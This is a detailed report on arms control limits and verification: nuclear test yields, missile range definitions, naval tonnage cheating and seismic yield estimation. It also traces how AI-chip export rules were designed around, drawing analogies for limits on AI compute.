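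According to the U.S. State Department's *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes*, a group of explosions could total up to 1,500 kilotons, but a group above 150 kilotons was allowed only if the other side could identify and measure each explosion in it. Foreign observers had the right to calculate each yield on site from the speed of the shock wave near the explosion. For groups planned above 500 kilotons, they could also set up a local network of seismometers in case the host had hidden an undeclared explosion among the declared ones.

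Weapon tests followed a stricter rule than explosions elsewhere. Under the 1990 protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, all explosions within a tenth of a second of each other and inside a circle two kilometers across count as one test, and their yields are added. At a weapon test site, two 100-kiloton devices fired simultaneously a kilometer apart would form an illegal 200-kiloton test. Elsewhere, the same two blasts would be a legal group explosion if observers could measure them both.

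Two 100-kiloton devices would count as separate tests if they were moved three kilometers apart at the test site. To address this, the protocol allowed a party to fire two tests above 35 kilotons within two seconds of each other only if both governments had agreed on how to verify them. A limit on each AI training run would need a similar rule for deciding when several runs count as one.

The location of an explosion determined which treaty covered it. Every underground nuclear explosion at a declared weapon test site counted as a weapon test, and every one elsewhere came under the rules for peaceful explosions. The two governments could check a location much more easily than a purpose, and they had found no way to separate the technology of a peaceful device from that of a weapon. They also looked for a way to allow single peaceful explosions above 150 kilotons without giving the host any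 military benefit, but found none. Under a separate agreed statement, developing nuclear explosives did not count as a peaceful use, so a government could not escape the rules for weapon tests by moving its tests to a new site.

### Range, payload and what a missile could do

The buyer of a missile can change its warhead after the sale. The MTCR's current list of controlled items, the *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024), therefore applies the 500 kg and 300 km thresholds to what a rocket or drone is "capable of", and requires governments to take account of the ability to trade range for payload. The exporter has to work out how far the missile would fly with a payload of exactly 500 kg.

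The rocket described earlier flies about 475 km with a 500 kg warhead. If the manufacturer sells it with a 1,200 kg warhead, it reaches about 1.6 km a second and flies roughly 255 km. It still belongs in Category I, even though the version on sale cannot reach the 300 km limit.

The rule can also work in the seller's favor. A smaller rocket with 1,500 kg of propellant, 500 kg of structure and the same engine performance and losses can carry 200 kg about 335 km, but 500 kg only about 175 km. No combination of payload and range meets both thresholds, so this rocket falls into the less restricted Category II.

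Both results depend on what "range" and "payload" mean, and for fifteen years the regime defined neither. Cruise missiles showed why this mattered, because they fly like aircraft, with jet engines, and burn more fuel per kilometer in the dense air near the ground. With 150 kg of fuel, a missile that burns 0.6 kg per kilometer at sea level and 0.4 kg at a higher altitude has a range of 250 km or 375 km, depending on which figure the exporter uses.

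France and Britain calculated range at sea level for the Black Shaheen, an export version of the cruise missile that Britain calls Storm Shadow and France calls SCALP. When the French company Matra was offering the United Arab Emirates a version of its Apache missile under the Black Shaheen name, the trade journalist Douglas Barrie reported that sources close to some member governments feared a breach of Category I, at least in spirit. France announced the sale in 1998, and it went ahead despite strong objections from the United States.

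Jeffrey Lewis reconstructs the dispute in *Storm Shadow, Saudi & the MTCR* (Arms Control Wonk, 2011). He cites the missile specialist Dennis Gormley for the sea-level calculation but adds that the missile actually flies a higher, more efficient route. According to some reports, the manufacturer had also reduced the fuel load to shorten the range. US Air Force intelligence nevertheless listed the range as more than 250 miles (about 400 km).

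A sea-level range figure would make sense for a missile that had to stay low all the way to avoid radar, but it fits poorly with a rule about what a missile is capable of, so the United States had the stronger argument on that wording. But the regime had no agreed method of calculation and no body that could impose one. Britain had been more cautious about another missile. FlightGlobal reported that the government blocked GEC-Marconi, a British manufacturer, from entering a missile in a competition in the Emirates because its range was close to 300 km, and approved it only after the company redesigned the missile to reduce its range.

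In September 2002, at American urging, the members agreed on definitions. Range is now the greatest one-way distance the system can fly by design, with full tanks and no wind. For a cruise missile, the exporter must assume the most fuel-efficient speed and altitude. Limits from a data link or operating instructions don't count, so a seller cannot bring a missile under 300 km by promising that software will stop it early. *MTCR Closes Some Loopholes*, a report by the Arms Control Association, quotes Richard Speier, a former US Defense Department official, as saying that the wording on cruise missiles "closed some very important loopholes".

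Payload now means everything the missile carries that it does not need to keep flying. For a cruise missile, this includes the warhead, the fuzes, and any removable supports and decoys. A missile with a 450 kg warhead and 60 kg of the other equipment therefore has a payload of 510 kg and meets the payload threshold.

Many in Washington thought the new definitions ruled out further exports of Storm Shadow. Britain appears to have agreed to sell it to Saudi Arabia in late 2009, although neither government had confirmed the deal when Lewis wrote. British officials had told American officials in 2006 that such a sale was likely. Lewis expected a protest like the one over the Emirates but found none.

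## Ships, missiles and chips designed up to the limit

Once designers know how a rule counts weight or range, they can work out the most capable design it allows. If the rule lets rivals build 10,000-ton cruisers, a navy that orders a 7,000-ton one risks facing stronger ships for the next twenty years. The maximum therefore tends to become the standard size.

### The treaty cruiser

Before 1922 most cruisers were far smaller than 10,000 tons. Britain's wartime classes displaced about 4,000 to 5,000 tons and carried 6-inch guns, and Japan's newest were only slightly larger. The American Omaha class displaced about 7,000 tons. The Hawkins class, on which the Washington conference based its limit, was an exception.

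Within five years of the conference, all five treaty navies had begun building cruisers of roughly 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. Britain, Japan and France started theirs in the autumn of 1924, Italy in early 1925 and the United States in October 1926. An 8-inch shell weighs about 2.4 times as much as a 6-inch one, so no navy wanted to be left with the older 6-inch cruisers.

A 10,000-ton ship could not carry eight or ten such guns, exceed 30 knots and also have armor that would stop 8-inch shells, so most designers gave up armor. France's Duquesne could make about 34 knots but had no armor belt along its side and only about 30 mm of plating around its magazines and turrets. Britain's Kent class had up to 4 inches of armor beside the magazines but only an inch beside the engines, which even a 6-inch shell could pierce. American designers saved weight so carefully that the Pensacola came out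 at about 9,100 tons, leaving 900 tons unused that could have gone into armor.

The treaty cruiser suited Britain poorly, because Britain wanted 70 cruisers to protect its trade and could not afford that many large ones. At a conference in Geneva in 1927, Britain proposed dividing cruisers into two types and limiting the lighter type to 7,500 tons and 6-inch guns (Naval Gazing, *Interwar Naval Diplomacy*, 2019). It wanted to limit the number of heavy cruisers but not of light ones (Szudarek, *The British Government and the Naval Disarmament Conference in Geneva (1927)*, 2014). The United States wanted equality with Britain in every class of ship, and the conference failed.

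The London treaty of 1930 set separate limits for heavy and light cruisers. It allowed the United States eighteen heavy cruisers, Britain fifteen and Japan twelve, and it capped the total tonnage of light cruisers, whose guns could not exceed 6.1 inches. Britain ordered light cruisers of 5,000 to 7,000 tons to get more ships out of its total. But a light cruiser could still displace up to 10,000 tons, and in 1931 Japan began building the Mogami, with fifteen 6.1-inch guns. The United States responded with the Brooklyn class, which had fifteen 6-inch guns, and Britain with ships of about 9,100 tons. Japan had also designed the Mogami's gun mountings so that it could fit 8-inch guns later, which it did after the treaties lapsed.

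### The pocket battleship

The Treaty of Versailles of 1919 allowed Germany six armored ships and limited replacements to 10,000 tons each, but set no maximum caliber for the replacements' guns. The Allies expected ships of that weight to be useful only for defending the coast.

The Deutschland, which Germany began building in February 1929, carried six 11-inch guns. By the cube rule, an 11-inch shell weighs about 2.6 times as much as an 8-inch one. Its designers saved weight by welding much of the hull, and its diesel engines gave it a very long range. The ship could outgun any treaty cruiser and outrun nearly every battleship, and only a few battle cruisers could both catch and outgun it. Journalists called it a pocket battleship.

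The designers had again kept the armor light. In December 1939 an 8-inch shell from the British cruiser Exeter pierced the Deutschland's sister ship, the Admiral Graf Spee, and wrecked equipment that the ship needed to process its fuel. The class also secretly exceeded 10,000 tons, although most of its advantage came from guns that the Versailles treaty allowed. The Washington treaty would have classed the Deutschland as a capital ship because of its guns, but Germany was not a party to it.

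France responded in 1932 by starting the Dunkerque, a 26,500-ton battleship fast enough to hunt the German ships. In 1935 Britain agreed to replace the Versailles limits on Germany's navy with a cap of 35% of British naval strength. The 1936 London treaty then lowered the maximum for cruisers to 8,000 tons and, as Naval Gazing notes, banned capital ships below 17,500 tons. Apart from carriers, its parties could no longer build warships between those sizes, which made it harder to exceed the cruiser limit a little at a time.

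### Missiles advertised just under 300 km

Russia advertises the Iskander-E, the export version of a ballistic missile used by its army, with a range of 280 km and a payload of 480 kg. Category I, the missile regime's most restricted class, covers missiles that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. If the advertised figures are right, the Iskander-E stays out of Category I, because carrying 500 kg would reduce its range below 280 km. The Russian army's version reportedly flies about 500 km.

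The BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile developed by an Indo-Russian joint venture, first flew in June 2001 with a stated range of 290 km. Its warhead weighs only 200 to 300 kg, so the main constraint was not the 500 kg threshold but probably Category II's 300 km range limit. Members added that limit in 1992–93, as Spector recounts in *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* (2018).

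India joined the regime in June 2016. In March 2017 it tested a BrahMos with a stated range of 450 km, and work followed on a version with a range of about 800 km. Nine months is very little time to add 160 km to a missile's range, so either the original could already fly farther than its stated range or its engineers had prepared the changes in advance. The regime's guidelines make no formal exception for exports between members. Membership probably mattered because it made Russia, already a member, more willing to approve the longer range.

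South Korea twice built missiles up to an agreed range limit. Spector reports that a 2001 agreement with the United States kept the range of its missiles below 300 km. The two governments raised the limit to 800 km in 2012, and South Korea tested a missile with that range in 2017.

### Chips built beneath the American export limits

American export limits on AI chips are national law, which one government can change alone. But for China they work much like Category I, because the government presumes it will refuse a license for chips above certain numbers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses such exports, introduced the limits in October 2022.

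Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so both the speed of a chip's arithmetic and the speed of its links to other chips matter. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a license for China only if it exceeded or met both of these numbers:

- Its links could carry 600 gigabytes a second.
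- It scored 4,800 for processing performance, which is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length of each operation in bits.

Nvidia's A100, then widely used for AI, could perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a score of 4,992. Its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. BIS had apparently based both limits on an existing product, much as the Washington conference had done with the Hawkins class. The rule determined a chip's performance from the highest figures in the manufacturer's manual or brochure.

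The rule restricted only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by changing its chips to fail one. In November 2022, a month after the rule appeared, it announced the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second and its processing speed unchanged. In March 2023 it did the same with the newer H100. The resulting H800 scored about 15,800, more than three times the processing threshold, but its slower links made it legal to sell to China.

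Slow links matter less if engineers can keep the chips calculating while data moves between them. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about 2.8 million chip-hours. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. DeepSeek's engineers overlapped communication with calculation and sent the data for each token to at most four servers. They also reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units (15%) for communication, though faster links would not have freed all of those units. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, trained its Kimi K2 model on H800s.

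Developers still said the controls hurt them. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not a lack of money. He meant the limits on the number and quality of chips it could buy, which engineering could only partly offset.

### The 2023 rewrite and the H20

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the old test in October 2023 and dropped the condition on links, so a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to bring a chip under control. Both the A800 and the H800 exceeded that score. The bureau explained that some chips below the old limits were "still useful for training advanced AI", as quoted by Export Compliance Daily.

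BIS also added a test of performance density, which is the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Without it, a buyer could have combined many small, efficient chips that each scored below 4,800. The rule also covered chips with a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

Within a month, press reports described Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20. It could perform 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gave it a score of 2,368, 1.3% below the 2,400 threshold. Its area of about 814 square millimeters gave it a density of 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold. Nvidia had kept the H100's large chip but disabled about 85% of its arithmetic capacity.

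The new rule did not limit memory speed or the speed of links between chips. The H20 could read 4,000 gigabytes a second from its memory, compared with 3,350 for the H100, and its links again ran at 900 gigabytes a second. A model has to read its parameters from memory to produce each token, so memory speed often limits inference more than arithmetic speed does. The H20 was therefore weak for training large models but good for running them, including for the many attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning.

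According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025, allowed them again in July and then announced that it would take 15% of the proceeds.

### The rules in late 2026

In January 2026 the United States began to consider sales of much faster chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) provides for case-by-case review of exports to China of chips that score below 21,000 and have a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* lists a score of 15,832 for the H200, and a score of 20,800 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second for the MI325X. The limits look like the MI325X's figures rounded up.

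This rule makes it harder to design a chip up to the limit. A chip qualifies only if it was already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, so a company cannot qualify by designing a new one that scores 20,999. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, whereas the 2022 rule relied on the manufacturer's claims. Shipments of a product to China and Macau also cannot exceed half of those to American customers. In July 2026 a US official told Congress that exports of the H200 to China had been "minimal" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

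Chinese companies could also rent computing power from data centers abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center that provides large amounts of computing to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold as a combined processing score of 12 million. That equals about 760 H200s, which could do slightly less than 10²⁵ FLOP of training in a year at 40% of their top speed. The score is a trigger threshold, because the Bureau will judge each application on its merits.

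Data centers that work as a unit count together, as closely timed explosions did under the test treaties. On the day the rule took effect, Morrison Foerster advised companies with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing that serves such customers from the rest.

### From rule to workaround to new rule

| Limit | Rule made | First design close to the limit | Next major change |
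|---|---|---|---|
| German armored ships: 10,000 tons | June 1919 | Deutschland begun, February 1929 | June 1935 |
| Cruisers: 10,000 tons, 8-inch guns | February 1922 | Treaty cruisers begun, autumn 1924 | April 1930 |
| Missiles of any payload: 300 km | 1992–93 | BrahMos first flown, June 2001 | Number unchanged |
| AI chips: processing and links | October 2022 | A800 announced, November 2022 | October 2023 |
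| AI chips: processing and density | October 2023 | H20 reported, November 2023 | April 2025 |

Chip designers responded much faster than warship designers because they could modify existing chips. The A800 and the H20 had some features slowed or disabled, while a new cruiser took years to design and build. BIS could also change its rule without China's agreement, whereas the naval powers had to agree among themselves. Even so, Nvidia moved faster than BIS. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip around the limit to enable AI, she would control it the next day. The government restricted the H20 sixteen months later.

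A short delay can matter for a long time, because a new export rule does not recall chips already sold. Nvidia could sell the H800 to China without a license for only about seven months, but DeepSeek was still using H800s to train V3 a year later. When companies asked for more notice of new rules, BIS replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for supercomputers.

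### Whether designing to the limit means that it failed

The H800 is good evidence of failure. Nvidia reduced the chip's link speed, which engineers could partly work around, and kept its full arithmetic speed for training, which the government most wanted to restrict. BIS in effect admitted that the limit had failed when it rewrote the rule. The limit on treaty cruisers may have failed in a different way, by making the typical cruiser larger. It gave every navy the same target, well above what most had been building. But American designers had studied 8-inch cruisers of about this size before the conference, so some growth was likely even without the limit.

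Designs that cluster just below a limit also show that the limit is constraining designers. The stated range of the BrahMos rose by more than half within a year of India's joining the regime. American heavy cruisers begun in 1941, after the treaties had lapsed, displaced about 14,000 tons but carried only nine 8-inch guns, no more than several treaty cruisers had carried. Their designers had wanted a bigger ship for years. Naval Gazing argues that the limits helped even against navies that cheated, since a "10,000-ton" cruiser that actually displaced 12,000 tons was less dangerous than a 20,000-ton one with 10-inch guns.

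A better test of a limit is what designers had to give up to meet it. The cruisers lost armor and the BrahMos lost range, both of which mattered in battle. The H20 can do 85% less arithmetic per second than the H100, so the 2023 rule did constrain training, but it did little to limit inference. The 2022 rule was the weakest of these limits because it let Nvidia choose which of two features to give up.

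## Checking warship tonnage without inspectors

The naval treaties limited a quantity that only the builder could measure accurately. Each navy reported the weight of its own ships, and no other party had the right to board them or enter the shipyards. Foreign navies had to check the reports against what their attachés (officers posted to embassies) could see, read or overhear.

The California State College at Los Angeles Foundation's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a study for the US arms control agency, found no sign that the negotiators had considered a body to check compliance. British ministers, though, had thought about inspection and decided against it. According to the historian Joseph Moretz, Britain was glad to keep outsiders away from its research stations, factories and magazines because it had learned through hard experience how to hunt submarines and was already using the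 lessons of the war to improve its guns and shells.

### What each navy had to declare

The 1922 treaty, as printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, required a party to tell the others when it authorized a new capital ship or carrier and when it laid the keel. It also had to report the ship's standard displacement (its weight without fuel), length at the waterline, greatest width, and average draught (the depth of the hull below the water). It had to report these figures again when it finished the ship. Cruisers had a 10,000-ton limit, but a navy did not have to declare the ones it built for itself. The 1930 treaty, in NavWeaps' text, extended the declarations to these cruisers and gave each navy a month after laying the keel to report.

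By the time a keel was laid, the builder had settled the design and ordered much of the material. The 1936 treaty therefore required notice before construction. According to the treaty text on NavWeaps, each party sent the others its building program in the first four months of the year. At least four months before laying a keel, it also sent the ship's weight and dimensions, engine power, speed, type of fuel, guns, torpedo tubes and approximate number of aircraft. If it then made an important change to the design, it had to report the change and wait another four months. The other governments had to keep all of this confidential until the builder published it.

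The longer list of declared figures made it harder to lie about weight alone. The engine power a ship needs for a given speed is roughly proportional to its displacement to the power of 2/3, so a ship 20% heavier than declared needs about 13% more engine power. But the builder supplied every figure and could make them consistent. Declared inventories of AI chips would have the same weakness unless someone else counted the chips.

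### Estimating weight from dimensions

A ton of seawater fills 35 cubic feet, so a foreign navy could estimate a ship's displacement by treating the underwater hull as a box and correcting for its shape:

Displacement in tons = length × beam × draught × block coefficient ÷ 35

The underwater part of a hull fills only part of a box with the same length, width and draught, and the block coefficient is that share. A cruiser 600 feet long and 65 feet wide, with a declared draught of 17 feet and a coefficient of 0.53, would displace about 10,040 tons.

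Suppose this ship actually floats one foot deeper than declared. The hull is fuller at the waterline than near the keel, and at the waterline it fills perhaps 70% of a rectangle 600 feet by 65. The extra foot therefore displaces 600 × 65 × 0.7 ÷ 35, or 780 tons. The builder can hide an excess of almost 8% by understating the draught by a foot.

Draught is the easiest dimension to lie about. Observers can estimate length and beam from photographs, but they cannot see the bottom of the hull. The depth marks on the bow show how the ship floats that day with fuel on board, while the declared draught is for a ship without fuel. With 2,000 tons of fuel and reserve water, the cruiser would float about two and a half feet deeper than its declared draught. An observer who misjudged that load by 800 tons could miss a one-foot understatement of the draught or wrongly suspect one. Observers also have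 to guess the coefficient, and raising it from 0.53 to 0.55 adds about 380 tons to the estimate.

The Division of Naval Intelligence's *Admiral Hipper* (1942), an American recognition sheet, gives an example of a false declaration that passed this test. It lists the German cruiser at 10,000 tons, with a waterline length of 639 feet 9 inches, a beam of 69 feet 11 inches and a draught of 15 feet 5 inches. Those figures imply a coefficient of 0.51, which is believable for a fast cruiser, but the ship's real standard displacement was about 14,000 tons. By the same method, the missing 4,000 tons correspond to about four and a half feet of draught.

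Observers at sea had a different problem, because they saw ships loaded. A British officer who helped hunt the Bismarck in May 1941 reportedly said that it "looked to be" about 50,000 tons. *Bismarck's Tonnage*, a newspaper article from that September held by the National Library of New Zealand, replied that nobody could judge a ship's displacement exactly from its appearance. His guess was very close to the ship's full-load displacement of 50,900 tons, but the treaty figure left out fuel, so his estimate could not be compared directly with the declared 35,000.

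### How much heavier the ships were

The best evidence of false declarations comes from Germany. At the Nuremberg trials in 1946, prosecutors produced a German document of February 1938 that compared the real displacement of four battleships with the figures given to Britain. The Battleship Bismarck Website's *Grossadmiral Raeder Testimony at the Nuremberg Trials* reproduces the courtroom exchange. The Scharnhorst and its sister were each 5,300 tons heavier than declared, and the Bismarck and its sister were each 6,700 tons heavier. Germany had also understated the draught, by a meter for the first pair and 80 cm for the second. On a hull the size of the Bismarck's, an extra 80 cm of draught accounts for roughly 5,000 of the 6,700 tons. Erich Raeder, who had commanded the German navy, did not dispute the violation.

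| Ship | Declared or listed tons | Actual standard tons | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scharnhorst (Germany) | 26,000 | 31,300 | 20% |
| Bismarck (Germany) | 35,000 | 41,700 | 19% |
| Littorio (Italy) | 35,000 | about 40,700 | 16% |
| Gorizia (Italy) | 10,000 | about 11,700 | 17% |
| Mogami (Japan) | 8,500 | about 11,000 | 29% |
| Yamato (Japan) | none | about 64,000 | none declared |
| Lexington (United States) | 33,000 | 36,000 | 9% |
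| Nelson (Britain) | 33,300 | 36,200 with its protective water | 9% |

The figures for the Italian and Japanese ships are rounded and less certain than the German ones. Estimates for the Mogami vary because Japan rebuilt the class soon after completing it.

A ship could weigh more than its declared tonnage without breaking a treaty limit. The Scharnhorst's real weight was well below the 35,000-ton limit, so Germany broke only its duty to report truthfully. Japan broke neither rule with the Yamato, because it laid the ship's keel in November 1937, after the treaties that bound Japan had lapsed. Naval Gazing calls the Mogami class "probably the most egregious violators" of the tonnage limit. The Mogami exceeded its declared weight by the largest proportion in the table, but it exceeded the 10,000-ton limit by only about 10%, less than the Gorizia did.

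Italy's oversized battleships also put it over its total tonnage allowance. According to Regia Marina's *Battleships Littorio or Vittorio Veneto Class*, Italy kept the right to build 70,000 tons of battleships during the building holiday, enough for two ships of 35,000 tons each. The two it began in 1934 totaled more than 80,000 tons.

Raeder said the German ships' extra weight came from internal walls added to make them harder to sink, and from designers who had not built a large warship for many years. The deeper draught was a nuisance to him because German river mouths are shallow. His account may explain why the ships grew, but not why Germany kept giving Britain the lower figures. His lawyer noted that a 1937 agreement with Britain let either side exceed the limit in certain circumstances. The British prosecutor answered that a side doing so had to notify the other first.

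The 1968 study concluded instead that the naval treaties had been honored and that the evidence did not support the charges about German battleships, though Raeder's admission contradicts this. It also found more violations under treaties with elaborate inspection, such as Versailles, than under the naval treaties, and attributed the difference to the way the victors had imposed Versailles on Germany. That may be part of the reason, but inspectors also find violations that would otherwise stay hidden. The study itself reports that Allied inspectors and attachés had measured Germany's evasions of Versailles with remarkable accuracy.

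### What foreign intelligence knew

In August 1936, during the Spanish Civil War, aviation fuel exploded aboard the Italian cruiser Gorizia and blew out part of its bow. The ship, which had been in service for more than four years, had to go to the British base at Gibraltar for repairs. According to the naval history blog Last Stand on Zombie Island, dockyard workers and British naval personnel could easily tell that it was far heavier and better armored than Italy had claimed. They reported this to their superiors, but Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, never raised it with Rome.

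American intelligence had less success with Japan. The Office of Naval Intelligence shrank from more than 300 people in 1918 to 42 in 1920, according to Munson's *ONI and the Washington Naval Conference of 1921-1922*. Its officers got about 95% of their information on Japan from Japanese-language publications that anyone could buy. They often could not determine the tonnage of Japanese ships, because the navy ministry issued deceptive figures and they could not tell how far off the figures were. The office assumed that every signatory would cheat, but that assumption did not help it work out which ships were overweight or by how much.

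Japan took greater care to hide the Yamato and its sister, the Musashi. In Nagasaki, the shipyard hung enormous curtains of rope around the Musashi. The navy called their 18.1-inch guns "special type 40 cm", which suggested a caliber of about 16 inches. An essay on NavWeaps traces what the Americans knew:

- In 1936 the American attaché in Tokyo sent word of Japanese plans for ships weighing between 45,000 and 55,000 tons.
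- By 1938 his successor knew that two battleships well above 35,000 tons were under construction. The British, French and German attachés guessed 45,000 tons, while the Soviet attaché expected barely more than 35,000.
- In October 1942 the Office of Naval Intelligence put the Yamato at 35,000 tons, with nine 16-inch guns.
- In February 1944 experts studied an aerial photograph and estimated at least 60,000 tons, then argued that such a ship would be impractical.
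- In August 1944, two months after a prisoner had explained the false name of the guns, the office's weekly bulletin still gave 40,000 tons.

The attachés' guesses in the 1930s were better than the official American estimate during the war. They were too low, but most correctly put the ships well above 35,000 tons. That was accurate enough to guide policy. After Japan refused to disclose its plans, the remaining treaty powers raised their own limit in 1938. The later estimates were worse partly because analysts found the true figures hard to believe.

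Suspicions could also be wrong. American officers came to believe that Japan was secretly fortifying its Pacific islands, which few foreigners could visit. The 1968 study reports that Japanese records did not support this belief, though it helped convince Americans that Japan would not keep its agreements. Inspections might have cleared Japan of that charge, as well as revealing the Mogami's true tonnage.

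### Why governments seldom accused each other

The historian Matthew Wright, writing for Navy General Board, argues that the declarations made accusations harder. Once a government had formally stated a ship's tonnage, calling the figure false meant accusing that government of breaking international law, which would affect relations far beyond naval matters. The accuser needed solid evidence, and Wright holds that none was available.

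Lack of proof probably explains American caution about Japan, but it doesn't explain Britain's silence about the Gorizia, which the British had examined in their own dockyard. Britain had other reasons. The treaties provided no court or penalty, and the usual remedy for a breach was to release the other parties from their obligations. Britain could then have built heavier cruisers, but it had spent years arguing for lighter and cheaper ones. The Washington limits were due to expire in four months anyway, and a public quarrel would have made it harder to bring Italy into the new London treaty.

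Accusing Germany would also have been awkward. Weapons and Warfare calls the Bismarck's real weight a "flagrant breach" of the naval agreement Britain had signed with Germany in June 1935. But the British navy had wanted that agreement partly for the information it would provide about German shipbuilding, and calling the German figures false would have meant admitting that the information was unreliable. Britain and the United States also had doubtful figures to defend, for the Nelson and the Lexington.

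### Whether the extra weight mattered

Germany's false figures did not give it a larger fleet than Britain had agreed to. Germany was allowed 35% of Britain's tonnage, or 183,750 tons of capital ships. Its four battleships totaled 122,000 tons as declared and 146,000 tons in fact, which still left room for its three pocket battleships. Raeder testified that Germany did not exceed the total before the war. The 24,000 hidden tons equaled about two-thirds of a 35,000-ton battleship, at a time when Britain had fifteen capital ships.

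The extra tonnage did make individual ships stronger. With 6,700 more tons, a designer could keep more protection for the same guns and speed, and the Bismarck proved very hard to sink. In May 1941 it destroyed the Hood, which had about the same standard displacement but was twenty years older. Three days later a much larger British force caught and sank the Bismarck after a torpedo from a carrier aircraft jammed its rudder. The Gorizia's three sisters were also better armored than most treaty cruisers, but a British force that included three battleships destroyed all three in one night in March 1941.

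The Yamato and the Musashi, by far the heaviest of these ships, had little effect on the war. Japan was reluctant to risk them, and according to HistoryNet, neither fired its guns in combat until October 1944. American aircraft sank both.

The United States could still have lost ships because it misjudged the Yamato's guns. The guns could reach 45,000 yards, compared with 42,000 for the American 16-inch guns, so a captain who trusted the 1942 estimate might have come within range without knowing it. American staff officers had the correct figure by the Yamato's last voyage in April 1945, more than seven years after Japan laid its keel.

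## Measuring nuclear test yields against the 150-kiloton limit

Both superpowers could measure each other's nuclear tests from abroad, whereas no foreign navy could weigh another country's battleships. An underground explosion of 150 kilotons sends waves through the whole Earth, and seismometers (instruments that record ground motion) on other continents detect them easily. But it was hard to convert the strength of the signal into kilotons accurately enough to tell whether a test was legal.

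### From a seismic signal to a yield

The explosion compresses the rock around it, and the compression travels outward as a P wave, much as sound travels through air. P waves pass deep through the Earth and reach distant stations first. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, gives the formula for turning a P-wave recording into a body-wave magnitude, or mb:

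mb = log₁₀(A/T) + B

A is the largest ground movement in the first few seconds of the wave, in billionths of a meter. T is the wave's period, the length of one cycle, usually between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds. B corrects for distance, because waves weaken as they travel. For waves of the same period, an increase of one unit of magnitude means ten times as much ground movement.

Seismic stations record different magnitudes for the same explosion because rock structures along the path focus or scatter the waves. Single readings typically have a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units. Analysts can reduce this to between 0.1 and 0.15 by correcting for stations that regularly read high or low. They then average the corrected readings.

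A second formula turns the magnitude into a yield Y in kilotons:

mb = a + b log₁₀(Y)

The constants a and b depend on the rock under the test site. American experts worked them out from explosions of known yield in Nevada and at a French site in the Sahara. The US government kept its values secret, but rough ones show how the formula works. The Office of Technology Assessment equates magnitude 4.0 with about 1 kiloton in hard rock, so the value of a is about 4.0, since the logarithm of 1 is zero. A typical value for b is 0.8. A 150-kiloton test in Nevada would then have a magnitude of 4.0 + 0.8 × 2.18, or 5.74.

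The same explosion at the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, would register more strongly. The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of a P wave's energy, while the older, cooler rock under Kazakhstan lets more of it through. Seismologists call the resulting difference in magnitude the bias. If it is 0.4, the constant a for Kazakhstan is 4.4, and a 150-kiloton test there has a magnitude of 6.14. An analyst who used the Nevada formula would get:

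Y = 10^((6.14 − 4.0)/0.8) ≈ 470 kilotons

That is more than three times the true yield. With a bias of 0.35, the estimate would be about 410 kilotons. Because b is less than 1, a small rise in magnitude corresponds to a large rise in yield, so the error in yield is proportionally larger than the error in wave height.

In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device, Longshot, on an Alaskan island with cooler rock beneath it than Nevada's. The Nevada formula put the yield at 300 kilotons, according to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993).

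Seismologists estimated the bias for Kazakhstan using surface waves, which travel along the outside of the Earth and largely bypass the hot rock deep under Nevada. They compared Nevada and Kazakh explosions that produced equally strong surface waves, and found that the Kazakh P waves were 0.3 to 0.4 units stronger. Measurements of heat flow and of other kinds of waves also indicated that the rock under the western United States was hot. But until 1988, American scientists had no independent measurement of the yield of any Soviet test, so they could not check the correction directly.

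### What a factor of 2 means

In the 1970s and 1980s American officials usually said that they could measure Soviet yields to within a factor of 2, meaning that the true yield had a 95% chance of being between half and twice the estimate. For an estimate of 150 kilotons, that range is 75 to 300. Most errors are much smaller than that. If the Soviet Union had exploded many devices of exactly 150 kilotons, half of the estimates would have fallen between about 118 and 190.

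The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that a 300-kiloton explosion has less than 1 chance in 40 of measuring 150 kilotons or below. Two such explosions would both measure that low about once in 1,600 attempts, and three about once in 64,000. Robert Barker, the Pentagon official who led the American negotiators on test limits, could easily have given Senate committees the impression that the Soviet Union was almost certain to get away with a test at twice the limit. He told them in 1987 that a test estimated at 150 kilotons might, "with 95 percent probability", have an actual yield as high as 300.

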